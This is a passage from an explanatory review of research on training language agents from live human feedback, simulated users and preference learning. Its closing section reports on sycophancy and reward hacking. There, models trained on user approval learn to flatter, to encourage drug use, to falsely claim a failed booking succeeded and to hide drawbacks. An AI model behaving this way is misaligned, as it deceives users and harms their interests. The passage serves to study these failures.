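Real users and real networks fit these assumptions only loosely, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if both assumptions held exactly, a higher score would not always mean a higher reward, because Z also depends on the answer. Suppose one answer makes every possible follow-up worth 10 more to the user than a rival answer does. Its reward is then 10 higher, but so is ln Z, so both answers get the same score. The user would send the same messages either way, and the method uses only those messages. The derivation helps explain why the scores might reflect what users want, but it doesn't establish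 that training maximizes their reward.

### Rewriting the answer

A model can also use a complaint to write a better answer. Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, call their approach *reinforcement learning from human interaction*. In one version, the model Llama-3.1-8B uses the user's follow-up to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, for example by adding statistics if the user asked for them. The rewrite and the original form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

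The other version also works for requests that got no follow-up. A language model summarises a user's past conversations in a short description, or *persona*, which might say that the user likes answers with concrete evidence. Llama writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that is given the persona picks the best and the worst to form a preference pair.

To test both versions, the researchers took the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 judged, as the user might have, whether each model's answer was better than ChatGPT's original one. The original Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons, the model trained on rewrites 52.0%, and the model trained with personas 51.3%. In a small study with ten human judges, the two trained models beat the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

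However, most of this improvement did not depend on what the follow-ups said. A third model was trained in the same way as the model trained on rewrites, except that Llama wrote the new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint. It won 46.3% of the comparisons, which accounts for nearly 14 points of the 19.5-point gain. The follow-ups contributed just under 6 points, and only half a point on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the questions don't come from any particular user.

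The method also relied heavily on a reward model to discard rewrites that were worse than the originals. Without this and other quality filters, training on rewrites produced about a tenth of the gain on users' own conversations. Some complaints were harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests.

The way Jin and colleagues prepared the data may have added to the noise. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new answers. A user's complaint that ChatGPT left out the statistics could therefore follow a Llama answer that included them.

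Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated and sent remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" about wrong solutions to maths problems. People had already marked the faulty steps for an earlier dataset, so the remarks were far more dependable than an ordinary user's. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn from a correction that doesn't include the right answer.

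### When a complaint is a poor guide

A few months earlier, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had reached a more cautious conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write two sets of replacements for answers that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o-mini was shown the complaint for one set and only the original request for the other. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to copy one set or the other.

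The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from WildBench. The original conversations came from WildChat or LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. The tests use different scales, but a higher score is better on both.

| Model and conversations | Short questions, without complaint | Short questions, with complaint | Long requests, without complaint | Long requests, with complaint |
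|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on short questions in three of the four cases and hurt on long requests in all four. Vicuna's score on long requests fell below the 26.0 it had before any training.

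Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Learning from failures may help with easier tasks but not with much harder ones. Or it may be that long requests usually spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely.

Another of their results supports the second explanation. If someone asks for a plot and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", a labeled plot answers both messages better, but the first message didn't ask for the label. A reward model compared the two sets of replacements. It preferred those written with the complaint in view 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request. Follow-ups often add new requirements, and training a model as though these were part of the original request teaches it to guess at things the user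 hasn't asked for.

Praise can also mislead. In the LMSYS conversations, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who tried to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did.

Self-distillation may have similar problems, even though it needs no stronger model and can lower the probability of particular words, and even though Qwen3 is much newer than Vicuna. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, the 4B model got worse on hard prompts, and so did the 8B model when it learned from random conversations. Follow-up messages may contain more information about how people like their answers than about how to solve hard problems, since someone who needs help with a proof often can't tell where it goes wrong.

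### Training an agent while people use it

Developers can also train on follow-ups continuously, as Cursor, the maker of a code editor, does with its users' reactions. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open system of this kind for OpenClaw, a personal agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. The agent keeps working while a separate program trains it on recent exchanges.

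A judge model reads each new message and extracts up to two signals about the agent's previous response. One is a verdict of +1, −1 or 0, decided by a majority of several votes. The other is a short hint, which the judge writes only if the message contains a real correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the verdict is −1 and the hint is to check the file first. The system then scores each word of the old response given the hint, similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method.

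These scores can be extreme enough to make training unstable, so the system limits them. In the tests with OpenClaw, it capped every log-ratio at −1 and +1, so the comma's −2.48 would become −1. The system also compares several hints and picks the one that best preserves the agent's most probable words, because a vague or irrelevant hint can pull the agent towards responses it would never have given.

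All the results for personal agents come from simulated users. A language model played a student who didn't want homework to look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row. When the three users shared one agent, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with verdicts alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints carry more information than verdicts, but many messages don't contain one.

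These preferences were simple rules that a programmer could have scripted as rewards. Grading was too brief if it had fewer than 100 tokens, and homework looked artificial if it contained bold text or numbered lists. The test therefore measures how quickly the agent adapts, but not whether it can learn things that are hard to program.

The researchers also compared training with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which store notes without changing the weights. When each simulated user had a separate agent, the methods were practically equal, with training taking 15.0 sessions and each memory system taking 15.1. Training was faster only when the users shared an agent, perhaps because their preferences were related. If one user wanted bold headings and another hated them, changing the shared weights could not satisfy both unless the agent could also tell the users apart.

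### Keeping the lesson in a memory

Memory can store rules for doing a task as well as preferences. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with an agent that handled requests from bank customers. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search its rules in later conversations. Without a memory, the agent succeeded in only 6.4% of attempts, although its model, Mistral Large, had access to about 700 policy documents. With one, it succeeded in 10.3% when it learned only whether each attempt had worked, and in 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after a failure.

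A written rule, unlike a change of weights, can be passed to a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used the rules Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, more than when it used its own.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The customers were simulated, the feedback was always right, and the same 97 tasks came up four times each, so a rule from one attempt could be close to the solution for the next. Tablan and colleagues did not measure whether the rules helped with new kinds of task. They work for The Memory Company, which developed the memory system they tested.

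### Practising how to take a correction

Even within one conversation, a follow-up helps only if the model understands what the user wants. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "be concise" after a long explanation. One leading model shortened the explanation, while another promised to keep its answers concise but left the explanation as it was. The words allow both readings, but most people would have expected the shorter version.

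The researchers, from Google DeepMind, treat using feedback as a skill a model can practise. One copy of a model, the student, attempts a maths problem. If the answer is wrong, another copy, the teacher, comments on the mistake, and the student tries again. The teacher needn't be better at maths than the student, because it has the solution in its context, along with instructions not to reveal it. The student gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right answer and 0 if it runs out of turns.

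*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same procedure and describes it as two loops. In the inner loop, the student learns about one problem from the teacher's comments, which stay in the context only until the conversation ends. In the outer loop, the rewards change the student's weights so that it makes better use of comments in general.

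This training also helped on other tasks. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash only on maths, but with a teacher's comments its success rose from 42% to 56% on language puzzles and from 33% to 37% on programming problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem and no teacher, left both figures almost unchanged. On a difficult set of maths problems, the trained model nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. In one example, the untrained model responded to a precise correction by repeating its wrong answer word for word.

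Cook and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary chat, in which the user reveals a problem bit by bit. Gemma 3 originally solved 62.7% of maths problems presented this way and 92.0% when given all the information at the start. Practice with a teacher raised the score on the bit-by-bit problems to 69.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it only to 63.7%.

The practice alone seldom led the model to ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier training stage. In that stage, the model learned from conversations where a useful question replaced some of its wrong attempts. To get useful questions, they let the model see the solution while writing them. After both stages, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when information was missing.

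This skill could help a model adopt a partner's conventions. In the tangram games, GPT-5 sometimes ignored a short name that a person had proposed, and a model with more practice at using feedback might have used it. But neither DeepMind study tested this. Both needed problems with answers that a program could check, and all the teachers were models. The teachers also had the solution or test results, so the student had little reason to learn when a correction is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could encourage sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

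### What people's edits add

Users don't always explain what they want. Someone who dislikes the opening sentence of a draft may just rewrite it. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied such reactions in 30 people, who each completed 20 tasks with an agent. Half wrote abstracts for scientific papers, and half made charts. Participants could message the agent, edit its work directly, change its plan, and correct a list of criteria that a language model drew up from their behaviour. The researchers later used these criteria to grade the agent's first attempt at each task.

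They let the agent build a memory either from messages alone or from everything people did, to find out what the other actions added. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the agent's first attempts met.

| Source of the memory | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.8 | 66.4 |
| Messages only | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| Messages and other actions | 84.9 | 75.6 |

Most of the improvement depended on edits and other actions. An edit shows what the user wanted without a description, just as the path a follower took in CerealBar showed how they had understood an instruction. But the comparison between messages and actions probably understates how useful messages are, because people who could fix a chart by dragging its legend had little reason to write about the legend. With only a chat window, they would have had to put more into words.

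For another group, the researchers changed the agent's weights after each task. They made preference pairs from the agent's first attempt and the final version the person had helped produce, marking the final version as better. This raised scores by 3.7 points on abstracts and 12.1 points on charts, while memory raised them by 3.7 and 9.9 points in a separate group. Users could inspect and correct the memory more easily, but the agents with changed weights read 63% less text for abstracts and 88% less for charts because they didn't need to look at their notes.

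When working on abstracts, the agents picked up 70% to 74% of what people had taught them about terminology and the surface form of the text, such as the customs of a particular conference, but only 42% to 43% of what people had taught them about framing a problem and being specific about its context. That customs were among the easier lessons is encouraging for teaching conventions, but customs of this kind are also easy to state.

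About 70% of each person's criteria also appeared in the criteria of most other people who did the same task. Some of these were probably professional conventions, and others were good practice, such as backing up claims with numbers. The rest were personal. For example, one writer liked numbered points and another avoided them. An agent that had adapted to one person got better at meeting both kinds.

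Combining what different people had taught was harder. Wang and colleagues tried merging the memories, training one model on everyone's data, and averaging the weights of separately trained models. All three methods improved the agent for charts, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. For abstracts, only averaging the weights helped, by 1.0 point. The other two made the agent worse than it had been before anyone taught it.

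## What live feedback adds to fixed datasets and simulations

Live feedback takes people's time, while developers can reuse recordings and run simulated partners with little human effort. It might still be worth the time because people can react to mistakes that only the agent makes, agree with it on meanings that nobody else shares, and use words that are newer than its training data. Reacting to the agent may also take people less time than demonstrating the whole task.

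### Mistakes that people don't make

An agent that copies recordings learns what people do in the situations people get into. A mistake may put it in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how these mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the agent departs from what the expert would do with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches. The agent's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps, this is 50² × 0.01 = 25, half the maximum possible loss.

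That is a worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output to choose the next one. If someone always replaced a wrong output with the right one, a program with an error rate of 0.01 would make 0.5 mistakes in 50 steps on average. Without these corrections, the average is about 9.4, because a mistake affects every later output until another mistake happens to cancel it.

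Their solution, DAgger, lets the agent act and has the expert say what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A program adds these answers to the original recordings, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats. If the agent then has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Handing someone the wrong mug might add 1, since the expert can swap it, and the bound is then 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Dropping the mug could ruin the whole task, which would make u as large as 50 and the bound 25 again.

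Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space. Extra recordings of a person driving did not help the agent, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which collected about one lap of answers per round, the agent stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained only on recordings often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

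The theorem assumes an expert who supplies the correct action, and approval doesn't supply one. A CerealBar leader who pressed disapproval when the agent turned right did not tell it whether to turn left or go straight. The guarantee better fits someone who edits a draft or takes over a robot's controls, though even they won't say what they would have done in every situation the agent encountered.

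Recordings have also proved better than the bound of 25 suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators that learn by raising the probability of each recorded action, as language models do. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the agent uses a single policy throughout the task and can match the expert. For a given number of demonstrations, the agent's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to the task's length, and no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. The earlier bound still holds, but it takes the error rate as given, whereas here longer demonstrations provide more examples, which training uses to lower the error rate. If the expert's behaviour varies, as a person's does, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the length, and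 interaction doesn't prevent this in general.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, replied that feedback should be counted in single steps rather than complete demonstrations, because an agent can ask an expert about one situation at a time. They proved that such answers can teach more than the same number of recorded steps if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. If a mistake loses at most 1 point on a task worth 50, their guarantee favours live answers as long as each takes less than about 50 times as much effort as a recorded step. On several simulated walking and running tasks, their method matched or beat imitation with half as many answers. The experts were neural networks, though, and people would be slower and less consistent.

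Live correction helps with an agent's own mistakes if the mistakes are recoverable and the corrections don't take too much effort. Mistakes in conversation are often recoverable, since a sentence or two is usually enough to clear up a misunderstanding.

### Judging the agent's current answers

An agent can still learn from approval by trying several things and finding out which one people prefer. Researchers can collect these preferences once, on the original model's answers, or keep collecting them as the model changes.

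Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why judgements of a model's current answers should be more useful than judgements of its earlier ones. Suppose a model nearly always writes long, rambling answers. Comparing two of them gives little information about which short answer would be best. After some training, the model writes short answers more often, so new comparisons are more helpful for identifying the best ones. In the paper's mathematical model, halving the remaining error can take four times as many comparisons if they all use the original model's answers. With answers from the latest version, each halving takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons.

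Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online training using Llama-3.1-8B. For the comparison in the table, they trained it on preference pairs and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers to match the one being trained.

| Answers came from | General requests (AlpacaEval) | Harder requests (Arena-Hard) | Maths (Math500) |
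|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| The original model | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| A version updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| The latest version | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

Training on the model's current answers worked clearly better, but no person reacted to those answers live. A fixed reward model scored the answers to requests, and a program checked the maths. Updating every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating at every step, so researchers can collect feedback in rounds, as they did in CerealBar.

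Collecting judgements on the current model's answers may also reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a model trained this way with fewer than 20,000 judgements matched one trained on 200,000 judgements of the original model's answers. Part of the saving came from choosing more informative pairs of answers to compare. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, 100 small networks each estimated which answer in a pair would win, and a program used their estimates to choose the pair whose outcome was hardest to predict. If the request is to classify a comment, comparing "positive" with "neutral" is informative, but comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" is not. The judgements came from a reward model that imitated human raters, so the saving with real people could be different. The predicted thousandfold saving at a million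 judgements is an extrapolation.

Judging a model's current answers does not always work better than judging answers collected before training. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of training models in several languages, judgements of the original model's answers raised the score by about 0.6, while judgements of current answers hardly changed it. The paper attributes this to the model continually adapting to the biases of a fixed reward model. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) cites evidence that which kind works better depends on the stage of training.

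Developers can reduce this problem by updating the judge too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert. When Qwen3-8B judged its own stories without help, they improved by only 8% as much as they could with the expert's scores, then got worse. When the judge regularly learned from the expert's new written comments, the stories improved by the full amount, with about a third as many expert judgements as training directly on the expert's scores. Judges that learned only from scores went wrong sooner, so the comments evidently contained useful information that the scores didn't.

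In all these experiments, the benefit came from judging the agent's current behavior. A rater could do this from a recent recording, without talking to the agent.

### Meanings that only two partners share

Live feedback can teach an agent conventions that people have only just invented. If a family has just started to call its chipped mug "Tuesday", a rater wouldn't know the name, an earlier recording wouldn't include it, and a simulated family would probably have chosen another. This is the best argument for the strong reading of *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, that agents cannot acquire symbolic competence without live feedback.

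An agent needs live interaction to learn what a particular partner means by a name, but its ability to learn names can come from other training. It can keep a new name in its context or in a memory, without changing its weights. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker learned to start conventions in simulated games, and people understood its shortened phrases. It is less clear that simulated games can teach an agent to adopt a person's names, since that speaker never had to listen.

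### Words newer than the data

A fixed dataset can't include changes in language that happen after it is collected. If teenagers start using an insult as a compliment, an agent trained on older data will misunderstand them, and a puzzled reply may be the first sign that the insult's meaning has changed.

When language changes, live feedback mainly helps an agent learn the change sooner. A newer dataset would eventually contain it too, much as extra recordings taught DeepMind's Playhouse agent the word "clear", and a user can often just explain the word. Live feedback should matter most for words that spread through speech or within a small group before anyone writes them down, and for old words with new meanings, because an agent that knows only the old meaning has no obvious reason to ask.

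Santoro and colleagues would add that learning from newer data is passive, since researchers choose the data. People change meanings for a purpose, such as making a conversation easier. Live feedback would at least show an agent whether a change it had proposed was useful.

### The cost of people and their substitutes

In CerealBar, the agent learned about as much from button presses as from demonstrations, and the button presses needed one player instead of two. Follow-up messages take even less extra work, because users write them anyway. But a live answer can take a lot of an expert's time if the expert has to wait for the agent to reach a difficult situation. Li and Zhang expect each live answer to cost more than a recorded step. Live feedback therefore takes the least extra work when it is a by-product of something people already want to do.

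Simulated users can be cheaper than any of these, but they are not very realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. They combined six comparisons into a similarity score from 0 to 100: how the customers wrote, gave information, asked questions and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how the customers rated it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

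The simulators were too easy to deal with. They gave complete information early and seldom showed real uncertainty. When the agent made an error, they tried something else without complaint, whereas people would object. The agent succeeded more often with the simulators than with people, and the simulators rated it higher. GPT-5.1's ratings of overall quality were too high by 18% of the scale. These are serious faults in a partner meant to teach conventions, because complaints and requests for clarification show an agent where its use of words has failed.

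More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, and four models designed to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2. Real customers may be even harder to simulate, since the people in this study were also playing roles from written instructions.

Zhou and colleagues also found that an automatic reward, which checked whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the right state, was largely unrelated to how good people thought the interaction was. This supports the weak reading, that nobody can write the whole reward by hand, as does the Playhouse agent, which did well on scripted tasks but poorly on people's requests.

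A simulator may also represent some communities better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Conventions belong to particular populations, so an agent trained only with these simulators might learn some populations' conventions less well.

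Simulated practice can still be useful. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, the UserRL system trained a mid-sized open model with simulated users until it outperformed leading commercial models, and tests with real people confirmed the result. A flawed simulator can evidently teach skills that carry over to people, but developers need to test with real people to find out whether it has.

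### What models learned from text

Language models are the best evidence against the claim that agents need live feedback to learn language and conventions. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* reviewed models that had learned only by predicting the next word of fixed text. These models could sometimes find a concept that connects several things, such as strings for particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, and they formed partial representations of the situations a text described. Santoro and colleagues found little sign that the models would create or change a convention to achieve a goal, and expected live interaction to help. But later models learned to use shorter phrases by training on television scripts and simulated games, neither of which included a live human partner.

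One reply is that text is full of recorded human interaction, in which people ask what someone meant, correct each other and settle on names. This is a good reason to think that symbolic competence has to come from people in some way. It does not show that people must react to the agent itself, because the people in those texts were reacting to each other.

Researchers still needed human listeners to show that the models' conventions worked, and GPT-5's failures with human partners show why such tests matter. But a test can show that an agent has a skill without having taught it. Testing and teaching do overlap somewhat, since developers who use these tests to choose between versions of a model let people's live reactions influence the result.

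Santoro and colleagues also wrote that interactive feedback can be more valuable than "orders of magnitude of scale". They cited an OpenAI experiment in which people compared summaries written by models. The experiment is good evidence that human judgement is valuable, but the people in it rated text rather than working out a shared meaning with the model.

### Whether children need correction

Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so they might not need feedback that a child needs. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much correction children get and whether they need it. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents rarely correct their children's grammar explicitly. If children learn grammar anyway, explicit correction can't be the main reason they learn it.

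Others have replied that parents give plenty of indirect feedback. A parent may say "huh?" after a garbled sentence, or continue the conversation after a clear one. This raises the problem of credit assignment again, because the "huh?" could be a response to the grammar, the pronunciation or the choice of word.

Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, experimented on small language models because researchers can't ethically withhold one kind of response from a child for years. The models first learned from what adults say to children in CHILDES, a collection of recorded family conversations. The researchers then trained reward models to predict how a caregiver would respond to a child's sentence, and used the predictions as rewards. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each reward changed the probability that a model's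 sentence was grammatical, for models that had first learned from one million or ten million words.

| What the reward favoured | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver reuses the sentence's structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| The caregiver doesn't ask for clarification ("huh?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| The caregiver acknowledges the sentence ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
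| The caregiver's reply stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| The caregiver responds warmly ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The effect of acknowledgement was not statistically significant. Reusing a structure had a large effect, even though caregivers need not intend to teach anything. They are more likely to reuse a sentence that was well formed.

Replies that stay close to the child's meaning may have done harm because caregivers often repeat a faulty sentence in its correct form. A child hears the correct form, but the model received only a number, which was favorable even though its sentence was faulty. The same problem arises with approval in Ross and colleagues' theorem, where a learner needs the correct action but gets only a judgment of its own.

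None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on standard tests, which check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. A reward that directly penalised grammatical errors did improve the scores. The caregivers' feedback may therefore have changed which sentences the models produced without teaching them general rules, though the tests cover only some of the mistakes children make.

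The experiment shows that ordinary reactions contain information about grammar, but it can't show that a learner needs those reactions live. The models learned from a fixed dataset of what caregivers had said in response to children. The experiment also covers grammar but not conventions, such as a family's name for its mugs, which a child still has to learn after mastering grammar.

### The argument from experience

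David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more general case for learning through interaction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that in areas such as mathematics and programming, AI developers are running out of human data that could improve their best systems, and that imitation cannot take an agent beyond what people already know. They think agents should learn mainly from a long stream of their own actions and the results. One example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

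Silver and Sutton also prefer rewards based on what happened over rewards based on a judge's prediction of what would happen. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good instead of guessing from the recipe. By this standard, a listener who fetched the wrong mug gives better feedback on the request than a rater who thinks it sounded clear.

The case against imitation is less convincing for conventions. AlphaProof can find a proof that nobody knew, and a program can confirm that it is right. But an agent can't discover a better meaning of "cup" on its own, because using the word correctly means using it as other people do. An agent that needs a new convention does have to learn from experience, but that experience must include the people who will use the convention, and they respond much more slowly than a proof checker.

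The table compares what different sources of training can contribute to learning language and conventions.

| Source of training | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people | Established words and grammar, and examples of people forming conventions | Reactions to the agent's own mistakes, or names that people agree on later |
| Simulated partners | Cheap practice at being understood and at using feedback | A particular person's private meanings, or proof that real people will understand |
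| Raters' judgements of recent behaviour | A check on the agent's current mistakes by ordinary standards | Meanings known only to the people in the conversation |
| Live approval and disapproval | Evidence of whether this person was satisfied | The correct action, or the reason for the verdict |
| Live corrections, edits and replies | Better actions or words, including private and very recent meanings | An answer for every situation, or assurance that other people would agree |

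## How training for approval leads to flattery and manipulation

Approval is evidence that a person was satisfied, but people can be satisfied with something that does them no good. This hardly matters when an agent is learning a convention. If a family agrees to call its chipped mug "Tuesday", then that is the right name for it. But if someone says that a mug with a metal rim is safe in the microwave, agreeing with them doesn't make it safe. An agent that trains on approval may get the same thumbs-up for agreeing in both cases, so it may learn sycophancy, which is pleasing people at the expense of accuracy or their interests, along with their words.

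### Why approval and benefit come apart

People like agreement even when it misleads them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people chat with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Some used a version that endorsed what they had done, and others used one that didn't. The first group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions, not their actions, but thumbs-up feedback would clearly have rewarded the version that made them less willing to make amends.

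People also judge an answer before they know what follows from it. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. One chatbot had trained on the immediate ratings of simulated customers. Its human customers gave it an average of 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding whether to buy. Once the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65.

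Finally, people see only part of what an agent does. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight sees the message "your flight is booked", but not the error that the booking system returned. The customer may give the agent a top rating and learn only at the airport that the booking failed.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count sycophancy among the most common forms of reward hacking. They argue that training favours such shortcuts because agreeable wording is easier for a model to produce than better reasoning.

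### How training magnifies a small preference

Developers usually want a model to earn more reward without straying too far from the policy it started with. The standard objective, as Wang and colleagues give it, is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the conversation so far, y is an answer, r(x, y) is its reward, and E is the average over π's answers. The starting policy is π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ by averaging ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over π's answers. It is zero if π has not changed. The constant β sets how heavily moving away is penalised, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

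If the network could represent any policy at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user describes a quarrel and asks who was right. The model starts out taking the user's side 20% of the time, and otherwise points out the user's share of the blame. The agreeable answer wins approval from 70% of the users who get it, and the other answer from 50%, so the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the 20% by exp(0.7/0.1), about 1,097, and the 80% by exp(0.5/0.1), about 148. The results are roughly 219 and 119, so the trained model takes the user's side 219/338 of the time, or about 65%.

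| β | Probability of the agreeable answer | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.69 |

Half the users approve of the franker answer, yet at the lowest β the model almost stops giving it. Average approval rises by only 15 percentage points, so a developer who watched only that number would see a modest improvement and miss how much the model's behaviour had changed. The penalty limits the change, but it limits real improvements just as much as flattery.

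Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), worked out when this happens in general. Under weak optimisation, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few very popular answers can outweigh the average. Suppose one in ten agreeable answers is so charming that everyone approves of it, while only 40% of people approve of the others. The agreeable answers then average 0.46, less than the 0.5 for frank answers. With β at 1 (weak optimisation), the agreeable share slips slightly below 20%. It rises to 79% when β is 0.1 (strong optimisation), and nearly all of those answers are charming ones.

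The starting policy matters too, because optimisation magnifies behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. If the agreeable answer starts at a probability of 1% in the original example, training with a β of 0.1 raises it to only about 7%, and an answer that the model never gives stays at zero.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far such training can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave especially good conversations a thumbs-up and especially bad ones a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with the new version. The conversations lasted only one or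 two turns and began from about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Conversations that did not mention the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
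| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience that followed if they tried it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, learned it too.

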